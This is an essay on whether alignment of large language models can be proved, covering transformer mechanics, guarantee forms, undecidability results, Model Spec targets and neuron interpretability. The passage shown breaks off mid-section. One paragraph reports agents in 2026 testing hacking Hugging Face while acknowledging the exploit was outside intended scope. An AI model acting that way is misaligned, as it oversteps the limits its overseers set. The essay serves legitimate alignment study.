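# Whether the alignment of deployed large language models can be guaranteed in principle

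## What a language model is and what a guarantee about it would say

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A second, much smaller program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chat assistants, coding tools and autonomous software agents all use this loop. Alignment is the attempt to make such systems behave as people intend. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes alignment from safety, which it defines as a system being unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm, and from assurance, which it defines as any evidence that a system is safe or aligned. Tests and a developer's good practice both count as assurance. A guarantee is the most demanding kind of assurance,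 a proved statement about how a system behaves.

Researchers disagree about whether such a guarantee is possible for a large language model. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no one can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems with a proof of safety or a sound bound on the chance of failure, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes with that aim. These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because they often concern different systems and different claims.

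### From text to probabilities

The program works on numbers, so the text is first split into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter (2022) compare ways of doing this in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, using the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Split character by character, it becomes 36 tokens. Split word by word, it becomes seven, but a vocabulary of whole words is very long and has no entries for new words. Current models use pieces of words, such as "ing" and "pre", along with whole common words and single characters, so they can represent any text.

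Vocabularies contain more than 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 201,088, and Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, reports about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B and about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some tokens don't represent ordinary text. OpenAI's vocabulary includes tokens that mark the format of a chat, so the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and its own reply as one sequence with markers in between.

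The model then processes the tokens using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. One table of parameters turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 3 70B each vector has 8,192 entries, so this table alone holds about a billion parameters. Further numbers encode each token's position, because word order would otherwise be lost. The largest open models are far bigger than Llama 3 70B. The model card *Kimi K3*, from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are used to process any one token. Its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, is about the same size, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

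The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 93 of them in Kimi K3. Most large language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, multiplying it by a table of weights and applying a simple non-linear function. Skip connections add each part's input back to its output, which preserves information between layers. A normalisation step keeps the numbers on a common scale.

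Serret explains attention as a kind of database lookup. An ordinary database returns the value whose key equals the query. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each position, then measures how well the query at one position matches the keys at the others. It turns those matches into weights that add up to one and returns the weighted average of the values. In "The kettle was hot, so I put it down", the query at "it" might match the key at "kettle" closely, and the vector at "it" would then take on information about kettles. A layer runs many lookups in parallel (96 in Kimi K3). In models that generate text, a mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Training fixes the rule for computing queries, keys and values, but which positions receive large weights depends on the text.

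Real models differ from this textbook picture. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a variant of attention that Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, and the other 24 use a different variant. A theorem about the standard layer therefore does not apply to such a model without further work.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since e to any finite power is greater than zero, every token gets some probability, however small. In exact arithmetic, a model with finite scores therefore never rules out any continuation by itself.

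A sampler draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, then repeats the process until it draws an end-of-text token or the reply reaches a length limit. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take as input at once. When the text outgrows the window, some tokens must be dropped. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) formally describes this as dropping the oldest token when the newest is added. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the earlier tokens still in the window.

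All of this fits on one line. Write V for the vocabulary, C for the context length, V^C for the set of all sequences of C tokens (padding fills out shorter texts), and Δ(V) for the set of all probability distributions over V. A model M with fixed parameters is a function

M : V^C → Δ(V).

The same input always gives the same distribution, and the only randomness is in the sampler's draw from it. Both V and V^C are finite, and *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) uses this to represent any such model as a Markov chain, a process that moves among states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. V^C can still be very large. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reports a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens for Kimi K3, and the context window is 1,048,576 tokens, so V^C has 163,840^1,048,576 members, a number about five and a half million digits long. Kimi K3 also accepts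 images and video, but V^C contains only text sequences.

### The model and the deployed system

People always use M as part of a deployed system, which consists of the weights, the sampler, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), the tools (programs that the model's output can trigger, such as a web search or a command line), the filters and the hardware. Changing any of the other components can change the output even if the weights stay the same.

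The sampler is the clearest example. Most samplers divide the scores by a setting called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities above shift from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so unlikely tokens become rarer still. Nazeri and colleagues drew replies to one fixed prompt from one model at two temperatures. They found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Four is a small count, but the increase is in the direction we would expect from the arithmetic, and it is enough to make the question "Is this model safe?" incomplete without the temperature.

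Whether the model runs in a loop matters even more. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that one pass through a neural network always finishes, because it consists of a fixed number of operations, and that operators cap the length of a reply in case the end-of-text token never appears. An agent runs the same model in an outer loop, so that it acts, receives the result as new text and acts again. This loop may never stop, and a check defined for a single reply does not automatically apply to a long chain of them.

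The software around a model can also correct the model's bad outputs. Suppose a program, the judge, can tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. An operator can run the judge on every output and replace each one that fails with a harmless stock reply. Melo and colleagues point out that the resulting system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network computes, provided the network always finishes. They concede that the main difficulty is then writing the judge. Still, the system has a proven guarantee even though the model alone might be thoroughly misaligned. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly state their guarantees for an AI agent together with the physical, hardware and software components around it.

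### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee has to name a system S, a set of inputs D, and a policy P, meaning a precise statement of which outputs or actions are forbidden. In its strict form it reads:

for every input x in D, the output S(x) satisfies P.

The probabilistic form allows for the sampler:

for every input x in D, the probability that S(x) violates P is at most ε,

where ε is a stated number such as one in a million. Some guarantees of the strict form are easy. If a sampler stops after 1,000 tokens, then no reply exceeds 1,000 tokens, on every input in V^C and for any weights at all. So it cannot be true that nothing about a large language model admits of a guarantee. The dispute concerns policies that people care about more.

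D needs particular scrutiny, because a guarantee over ten thousand listed prompts and a guarantee over all of V^C can look identical in a summary. The source of the probability needs the same scrutiny. In the formula above, the input is fixed and only the sampler is random. Nazeri and colleagues note that some earlier studies instead estimate the failure rate over prompts that the researchers draw from a dataset. A system that fails on only one prompt in a million, but fails on that prompt every time, could have an excellent rate over a dataset and still give no protection to the user who types that prompt.

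Nazeri and colleagues show in detail what the probabilistic form involves. They define a set of forbidden replies such that a forbidden reply stays forbidden however it is continued. All possible replies to one prompt form a tree, with one branch per vocabulary token at every step. The exact probability of harm, p, is the sum of the probabilities of all forbidden paths through the tree. For replies of L tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are about |V|^L paths, far too many to add up. They therefore search part of the tree and add up the probabilities of only the forbidden paths they find, which gives a total that can never exceed p.

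That total is a sound lower bound on p. It can prove that p exceeds a promised limit of ε, but proving that p stays within the limit requires an upper bound, because the unsearched part of the tree may contain any number of further violations. Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a guarantee either a proof for all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of violation. They also accept a weaker guarantee, an estimate of such a bound that approaches a correct one as computation grows. That estimate may still be wrong at any given moment, so it does not prove anything about the system in hand.

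Even a proved ε must be considered alongside the scale of use. Großmann warns that rare failures accumulate. At a rate of one violation per million replies, a billion replies would contain about a thousand violations.

### Verifiers, and what they have access to

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a policy and either approves the system as satisfying the policy or rejects it. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the policy, and complete if it approves every system that satisfies it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

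A guarantee requires a sound verifier, because any system that a sound verifier approves satisfies the policy, even if the verifier also rejects many good systems. If the verifier is incomplete, a developer may have to discard or redesign a system that was fine. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no verifier for highly expressive systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. That theorem does not apply to incomplete verifiers, so the practical question is whether a sound verifier will ever approve a system worth using.

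Verifiers also differ in what they can inspect. A black-box verifier sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box verifier can also read its weights. In the experiment with two temperatures, plain sampling at 0.7 produced no harmful replies, so the best lower bound on harm that Nazeri and colleagues could get from it was zero. Their method uses vectors from inside the network to steer the search towards branches where harmful text is more likely, and it produced useful lower bounds even where the true probability was extremely small. Any outsider with enough hardware can work this way on a model with published weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. When a company offers a model only over the internet, outsiders usually have only black-box access, but the company can still inspect the weights. An argument that no amount of questioning can establish a model's safety may therefore be correct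 for outsiders but not apply to the company.

### Four meanings of "achievable in principle"

Someone who asserts or denies that guaranteed alignment is achievable in principle may have any of four claims in mind:

- Existence: some system satisfies the policy.
- Construction: someone can build such a system.
- Proof: someone can prove of one particular system that it satisfies the policy.
- General decision: one procedure can take any system whatever and answer correctly whether it satisfies the policy.

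That an aligned model exists, that someone can build one, that a particular model can be proved aligned, and that a general procedure can decide whether any given model is aligned are four different claims. The first is easy to establish when the policy only forbids things, because parameters that give the end-of-text token an overwhelming score at every step yield a model that almost never produces any text, harmful or not. It becomes a serious claim once the policy also requires the model to be useful. A laboratory could train an aligned model and have no means of showing that it had. Most of the confusion arises over the difference between the last two claims, since a proof that one model is aligned does not provide a procedure that works for every model.

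A pocket calculator makes this clear. The essay *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* uses the example as a concession, although its own view of predicting advanced AI is gloomy. Suppose a universal checker could examine any device and report correctly whether it works as a calculator. Give it an odd device that, when somebody presses the equals key, first runs some arbitrary computer program T and displays the correct sum only after T has finished. This device works as a calculator exactly when T eventually stops. A checker that was right about all devices would therefore also settle, for any program, whether that program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do so. Hence there is no universal checker. (Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.)

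Although no checker can work for all devices, it is still possible to prove that a particular device, such as an ordinary calculator, adds correctly. Its adding circuit handles one column of digits at a time and passes a carry to the next. An engineer can check all 200 cases for a single column, since each of the two digits has ten possible values and there either is or isn't an incoming carry. If every column gives the right answer whenever it receives the right carry, and the first column starts correctly, then the whole sum is right.

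The essay nevertheless requires developers who want to guarantee safety to show at least that their system never runs arbitrary programs. This requirement is too strong, because some guarantees hold whatever programs the system runs. For example, a system could run any program a user supplies but pass every output through a filter that deletes a certain word. One can prove that the word never appears without knowing what the programs do.

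A reader of any impossibility argument should therefore ask which of the four claims it denies. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program harms humans. Their proof works like the odd calculator, using a program that first runs T and then does harm. It rules out only general decision. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which itself regards powerful AI systems as uncontainable, notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues also reject general decision, but they affirm construction and proof. They argue that a system has the desired property if it is built from components that provably have it, combined only by operations that preserve it. The journal version of their work, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of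 artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), takes the same position.

Theorems of this family assume that aligned programs exist, since they apply only to properties that some programs have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita writes that condition into the definition of an alignment property. The same paper argues that safety and generality cannot both be maximised, so verifiably safe general AI is not just an engineering problem that has yet to be solved. One of its corollaries implies, however, that exhaustive search can decide whether a single fixed, finite structure is safe, though the search may need a prohibitive amount of computation. The corollary rules out a certificate that covers all possible finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this wider certificate matters because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of those configurations next. That argument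 has some force for systems that rewrite their own code, but much less for a model whose weights stay fixed in a known data centre.

Großmann's argument is harder to classify. It concludes that reliably building or certifying an aligned system is generally infeasible, even after somebody has specified the target. But the theorems Großmann cites against verification are mostly worst-case results about general procedures. Großmann grants that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. The step from all systems to a particular one depends heavily on deployment being open-ended, and so on how large D has to be.

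## Stating the property to be guaranteed

In its simplest mathematical form, the policy P in a guarantee is the set of forbidden outputs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines it this way. Nobody has written down such a set for alignment as a whole. Engineers can write one for parts of what people want from an aligned system, and those parts differ greatly in how easy they are to check.

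### From listed strings to human values

The easiest policy to state is that a system never emits a listed string, such as a customer's password. A simple text search of the reply will find any violation. The search has to run over the text rather than the tokens, because a model can produce the same word as one token or as several. The policy is narrow, since a reply that gives the password backwards, or with a space after each letter, complies with it.

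A developer may instead require that a system always emit valid JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, with fixed rules about brackets, commas and quotation marks. The system violates this policy if a parser (a program that reads the format) rejects a reply once the reply ends. An empty reply isn't valid JSON, so silence no longer satisfies the policy. A reply that is correct until the length limit cuts it off before the last bracket also fails. A proof therefore has to show that the system finishes within the limit and makes no errors of form. The parser checks only form, so an invoice with the wrong total can pass.

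A sequence of actions violates the policy "never call a payment tool without approval" if it includes a payment with no matching approval earlier in the record. A monitor can look for the approval before it lets each payment through. Under Amer and colleagues' definition, a sequence that has broken the rule stays forbidden whatever follows, so a later approval does not excuse an unapproved payment. To make the policy precise, someone must decide who may approve payments, whether one approval covers a single payment or a month of them, and whether buying a gift card counts as paying. A program can then apply those decisions mechanically.

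"Never state a falsehood" is harder, although most people understand it. A checker would have to separate assertions from fiction, quotation and guesswork, and then know the facts. Nobody can yet check a confident statement about next year's prices, for example. Amer and colleagues show that even for arithmetic, no program can sort all true statements from false ones if outputs may be of any length. They recommend writing requirements about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. A developer could also substitute a narrower policy, such as requiring every passage in quotation marks to appear word for word in the cited document. A text search can check that, but an accurately quoted passage may still be false.

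Whether a reply breaks the policy "never help cause harm" depends on what people later do with it. Großmann describes a small hacking group that can break into familiar systems but gives up on an unfamiliar one. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each answer is permissible on its own, but together they may make the break-in possible. The same answers would be useful to the network's administrator, so a checker that sees only the text cannot distinguish harmful use from legitimate use. Blocking all such answers can also cause harm because, as Amer and colleagues point out, a withheld answer may have contained a warning or a remedy.

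People do not even agree on what would violate the requirement to "act on human values". *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These can conflict. Suppose a user tells an assistant to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks it to order a chocolate cake. Following the latest instruction means ordering the cake, while following the earlier one, and perhaps protecting the user's health, means refusing. Requiring the assistant to do whatever a decent person would do is not enough either, because people may judge the same act differently when an AI system does it. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) discusses studies in which people did not always judge humans and AI systems alike.

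### Großmann's case that alignment is not well defined

Großmann warns against diagnosing misalignment afterwards from the damage, even if nobody can define alignment in advance. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone fixes the relevant intention beforehand, people can call almost any bad result "unintended", and the diagnosis becomes nearly impossible to refute. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000. The system would have looked aligned given the knowledge and intentions of that year. If transformers later did severe harm to society, anyone judging the system by its consequences would relabel it as misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by judging an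 action on what people could have known at the time.

A misaligned system may do no damage. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in 2026, one agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that its peers were doing it anyway. The agents were misaligned because they exceeded the limits of the task, regardless of how much harm followed. Likewise, a proof that a system satisfies P fails if a single output violates P on an input the proof covers, but a harmful outcome by itself does not refute it.

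Fixing the target in advance brings its own difficulties, which Großmann sorts into normative, epistemic and dynamic problems.

The normative problem is to decide what the target should be, given that people's values conflict. It arises even in narrow technical work. To remove gender bias from a model's word associations, researchers had to judge which links were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. They deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) explains why such judgments are hard to check. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but no comparable test exists when people disagree about whether a self-driving car should protect the young at the expense of the old, and both sides may hold coherent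 and reasonable views.

The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. People's behaviour is only partial evidence of their values, and consequences may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a therapy. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help could then serve an attacker. A formal policy about consequences would therefore need a world model, a formal description of how actions lead to outcomes.

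The dynamic problem is that the target of alignment changes over time. Views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed within decades. AI systems may themselves cause some of this change, an effect Großmann calls performative target shift. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may become more willing to accept AI agency, and would then judge later systems by norms that earlier systems helped shape.

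These problems affect a proof to different degrees. A proof remains valid despite moral disagreement because it is relative to a chosen policy, although people who reject that policy will care less about the result. If values change, a theorem about a policy written in 2026 will still be true in 2030, but the policy may be out of date. The epistemic problem is the most serious of the three for any policy that mentions consequences, because whether an output is a violation may depend on facts unavailable to the system and its checker. It hardly affects policies about strings, formats and tool calls. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions.

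### Choosing the principles by a fair process

One reply to the normative problem is that nobody needs to find the correct values. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that two familiar targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give AI systems too little guidance. It also argues that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. The paper proposes aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process.

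Researchers have attempted such a process. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies in which 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI system, some without knowing what position they would occupy. Those who didn't know their position more often chose principles that prioritise the worst-off than those who did, and more often endorsed their choice on reflection. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how models should behave, then changed some of its rules where respondents disagreed with them (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Schuster and Kilov agree that a procedure everyone accepts as fair could give people a reason to accept outputs they think are wrong, much as voters accept an election they have lost. They argue that current methods, which train models on crowdsourced moral judgments, human feedback or written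 principles, don't yet provide such a reason.

Großmann considers a fair process more plausible than a single correct value system, but objects that this replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. That is true, but it is still progress, because people who disagree about euthanasia may agree on how to vote about it, and the vote produces a dated text that a proof could in principle refer to.

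The remaining difficulty for a proof is that a fairly chosen principle can still be imprecise. A fair process could produce "Prioritise the worst-off", for example, and the principle might still not determine which of two replies to a medical question is forbidden. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that in a substantial share of the data in which people label one of two replies as better, the stated principles conflict or favour neither reply. In these cases the labeller's judgment determines the result, not the agreed text. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares labellers to judges, since they must decide what abstract principles require in each case, and argues that they have too much unexamined discretion.

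### OpenAI's Model Spec as a target

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is a real target of this mixed kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. For grey areas, OpenAI supplies lists of considerations and worked examples, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". It does not expect explicit rules to ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

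The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec organises its guidance around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict. He also quotes OpenAI's argument that literal obedience is not enough because it fails in cases nobody anticipated. OpenAI thinks a model that privately decides what people "really" want would be no better, because it would undermine their agency.

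Several of the Spec's examples show which requirements a proof could cover and which it could not. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a business trip for which the model must stay within a $4,000 budget. A program can add up the bookings and refuse any that would exceed the total, so this limit is a provable policy. In another example, a user wants a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family. Checking whether it has done so requires understanding what it told the airline and knowing whether that is true.

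A third example falls in between. The user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must stop if the bank details change, which is a common sign of fraud. Once someone has thought of this case, an engineer can write a rule that the account number must match the stored one. But the Spec also relies on judgment for cases that nobody has thought of, so no finite list of such rules covers all of it. "Use good judgment where the instructions run out" does not define a set of forbidden outputs. A developer could make it precise by requiring a particular grading program to approve every reply, but a proof would then concern the grader's verdicts, and would not show whether those verdicts match good judgment.

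The text of the Spec also changes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) dates the previous version to 18 August, ten weeks before the October version, and reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. A proof about the August text would have to be checked again against the October text. OpenAI does not claim to have a proof and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

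### What an informal target rules out

Nobody can currently prove that a system is "aligned" in the full sense, because without a precise P there is no statement to prove. This does not show that any system is misaligned, and it does not affect whether narrower policies can be guaranteed. Disagreement about human values, for example, does not rule out guaranteeing a $4,000 spending limit.

Proofs of narrow policies can also accumulate. If any system that leaks passwords is misaligned, then a proof that a system never emits them rules out one way of being misaligned, and a second proof can rule out another. But no number of such proofs establishes that the list of ways to be misaligned is complete. Amer and colleagues make the same point about guards, noting that even exact enforcement of a policy does not show that the policy adequately captures safety.

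A guarantee can mislead customers when the seller describes it more broadly than what was proved. Suppose a company sells an agent that pays invoices, with a monitor that blocks every payment of $5,000 or more that lacks a recorded approval. Its engineers prove that the monitor works on every input, and the company advertises the agent as "provably aligned". A fraudster then poses as a supplier, announces a new bank account and sends three invoices for $4,800 each. The agent pays all three, and the customer loses $14,400. The proof is still correct, because no payment reached $5,000. But the customer had taken "aligned" to cover fraud and had stopped telephoning suppliers to confirm changes of account.

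*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* uses the term "alignment-washing" for alignment processes that create a false sense of ethical compliance. A valid proof can have that effect as easily as a weak test can. Amer and colleagues want anyone who offers an assurance to state precisely what it covers and to separate what they have proved from what they have measured or expect. An accurate promise in the brochure would have been that the agent never sends $5,000 or more in one payment without a recorded approval, and a customer who read that would have had good reason to keep telephoning.

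## Testing the argument from functions spread across the parameters

Once a developer has a precise policy, someone still has to prove that the system satisfies it. A common objection is that the inside of a large language model makes this impossible, because nobody can open the weights and find the part that stops the model from leaking a password. Written out in steps, the objection runs:

1. A large language model encodes each of its functions across many parameters, and each parameter serves many functions.
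2. So nobody can single out one part of the model as "the safety function".
3. So nobody can check what the model will do.
4. So nobody can guarantee how the model will behave.

Researchers call the arrangement in the first line distributed encoding. The argument starts from two points that Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) report in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*. Single neurons in large transformers often encode several unrelated features, and the tools for tracing causes inside a network are not yet tractable for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They recommend that developers design models to be easier to interpret, and they do not conclude that guarantees are impossible.

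### Three features in two neurons

The best-known account of how this sharing arises is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. A network with five features and two neurons stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but stored more than two, as overlapping directions, when each was rarely active.

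The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and two neurons. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Each feature gets an arrow of length one, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To store A alone at strength 1, the network sets its two neurons to (1, 0). To read a feature back, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching entry of that feature's arrow and adds the two products. The readouts for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference caused by the overlap between the arrows. A ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, turns the readouts into 1, 0 and 0, which is the original list.

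The code is less accurate when features occur together. With A and B both at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU both features come back at half strength. With all three at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every output is zero. Rare features seldom coincide, so training can still produce this code despite these errors.

Neither neuron is dedicated to a single feature. The first responds to all three, and deleting it damages all three. Yet if A alone is active at any strength a, the readouts are a, −a/2 and −a/2, and the ReLU returns a, 0 and 0. The same holds for B and C by symmetry. This proves that the distributed code exactly recovers every input with one active feature, and there are infinitely many such inputs.

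A second property holds on an even larger set, where the strengths a, b and c can take any non-negative values. The readout for A is a − (b + c)/2, which cannot be positive when A is absent, so the network provably follows the policy "never report an absent feature". It does not follow the policy "report every feature that is present". Neither conclusion required finding where the network stores A.

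### The step that fails

An even simpler example refutes the claim that distributed encoding always rules out a guarantee. We start with a dense model, one in which almost all the weights are nonzero, such as Llama 3 70B. We set every weight in its last layer, which computes the token scores, to zero, then add a fixed score of 1,000 for the token "No" and 0 for every other token. The sampler always picks the highest-scoring token and stops after one. The model now refuses every request with "No", because multiplying any finite numbers that reach the last layer by zero removes their influence. The tens of billions of other parameters are unchanged and no better understood.

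This model is useless, and a defender of the argument can fairly reply that the parameters its functions were spread across no longer affect its output. The question is about useful models, whose outputs do depend on such parameters. But the triangle network's outputs also depend entirely on shared neurons, and it still permits a proof, so this kind of dependence does not by itself rule one out.

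The step from "no part is the safety function" to "nobody can check what the model will do" is invalid. A guarantee is a statement about outputs, so proving one requires following the arithmetic from the inputs to the outputs, and anyone with white-box access knows every weight in that arithmetic. The proof can work even if the functions people would like to find have no specific location in the network. The argument's final step also fails, as the earlier example of a judge that screens every output showed.

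The argument still identifies a serious difficulty, because proofs can require more computation when features share neurons. Suppose someone wants to prove that the triangle network never reports B when B is absent, while A and C can each have any strength from 0 to 1. A method that needs little computation records only the range of each neuron, which is −0.5 to 1 for the first and −0.87 to 0 for the second. Those ranges allow the pair (−0.5, 0), which no mixture of A and C produces, and at that pair the readout for B is 0.25. The method therefore cannot rule out a false report, although the exact formula shows that none occurs. If each feature had its own neuron, B's neuron would stay at 0 and the same method would succeed.

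A more careful method can track how the two neurons vary together. In a network with dozens of layers and thousands of neurons per layer, this takes a lot of computation, and any looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next. Splitting the problem into cases is also difficult. If a layer stores 1,000 features and any ten can be active at once, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations. Proofs may therefore become extremely long unless someone understands the mechanism well enough to shorten them, which is the aim of research on compact proofs.

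### How much individual neurons reveal

How serious a problem this is in practice depends partly on how entangled the functions in real models are, and researchers disagree about that more than they did a few years ago. In 2023 an OpenAI project asked GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and superposition became the leading explanation for why so many neurons seemed polysemantic.

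Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates from a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. One famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which had seemed an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now interprets it as responding to pointed, V-shaped outlines, including those of flames and foxes, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

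The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress because both the model and the criterion changed, as Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *I Can See Everything*, though he still calls the work important. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in that model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. This figure still depends on what counts as one meaning, and IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose.

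In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported better measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Using a short written description of a neuron, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text.

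inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person might understand every one of those neurons and still face a very long explanation of a single token.

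A model can distribute a fact across many neurons and still leave it readable, although the original argument conflates being distributed with being unreadable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

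These findings make it more plausible that researchers can work out what a model is doing in ordinary cases. They don't provide a guarantee, because they are averages and samples. Average loss could rise by only 2.9% even if the model's behaviour changed completely on one rare prompt, and a proof would have to cover the cases in which a neuron's description is wrong. Nanda also says in Hindustan Times that a neuron that looks harmless by itself could form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another. Researchers with a complete list of neuron descriptions would therefore still have to work out what the combinations do.

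### Proving that an explanation matches the model

Many researchers have tried to work around shared neurons by training an interpretable replacement network, which copies part of a model but keeps only a few units active at a time, each with a readable label. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the vectors that pass between layers, while transcoders imitate a feed-forward network. Circuit tracing then follows how one unit influences another from prompt to output.

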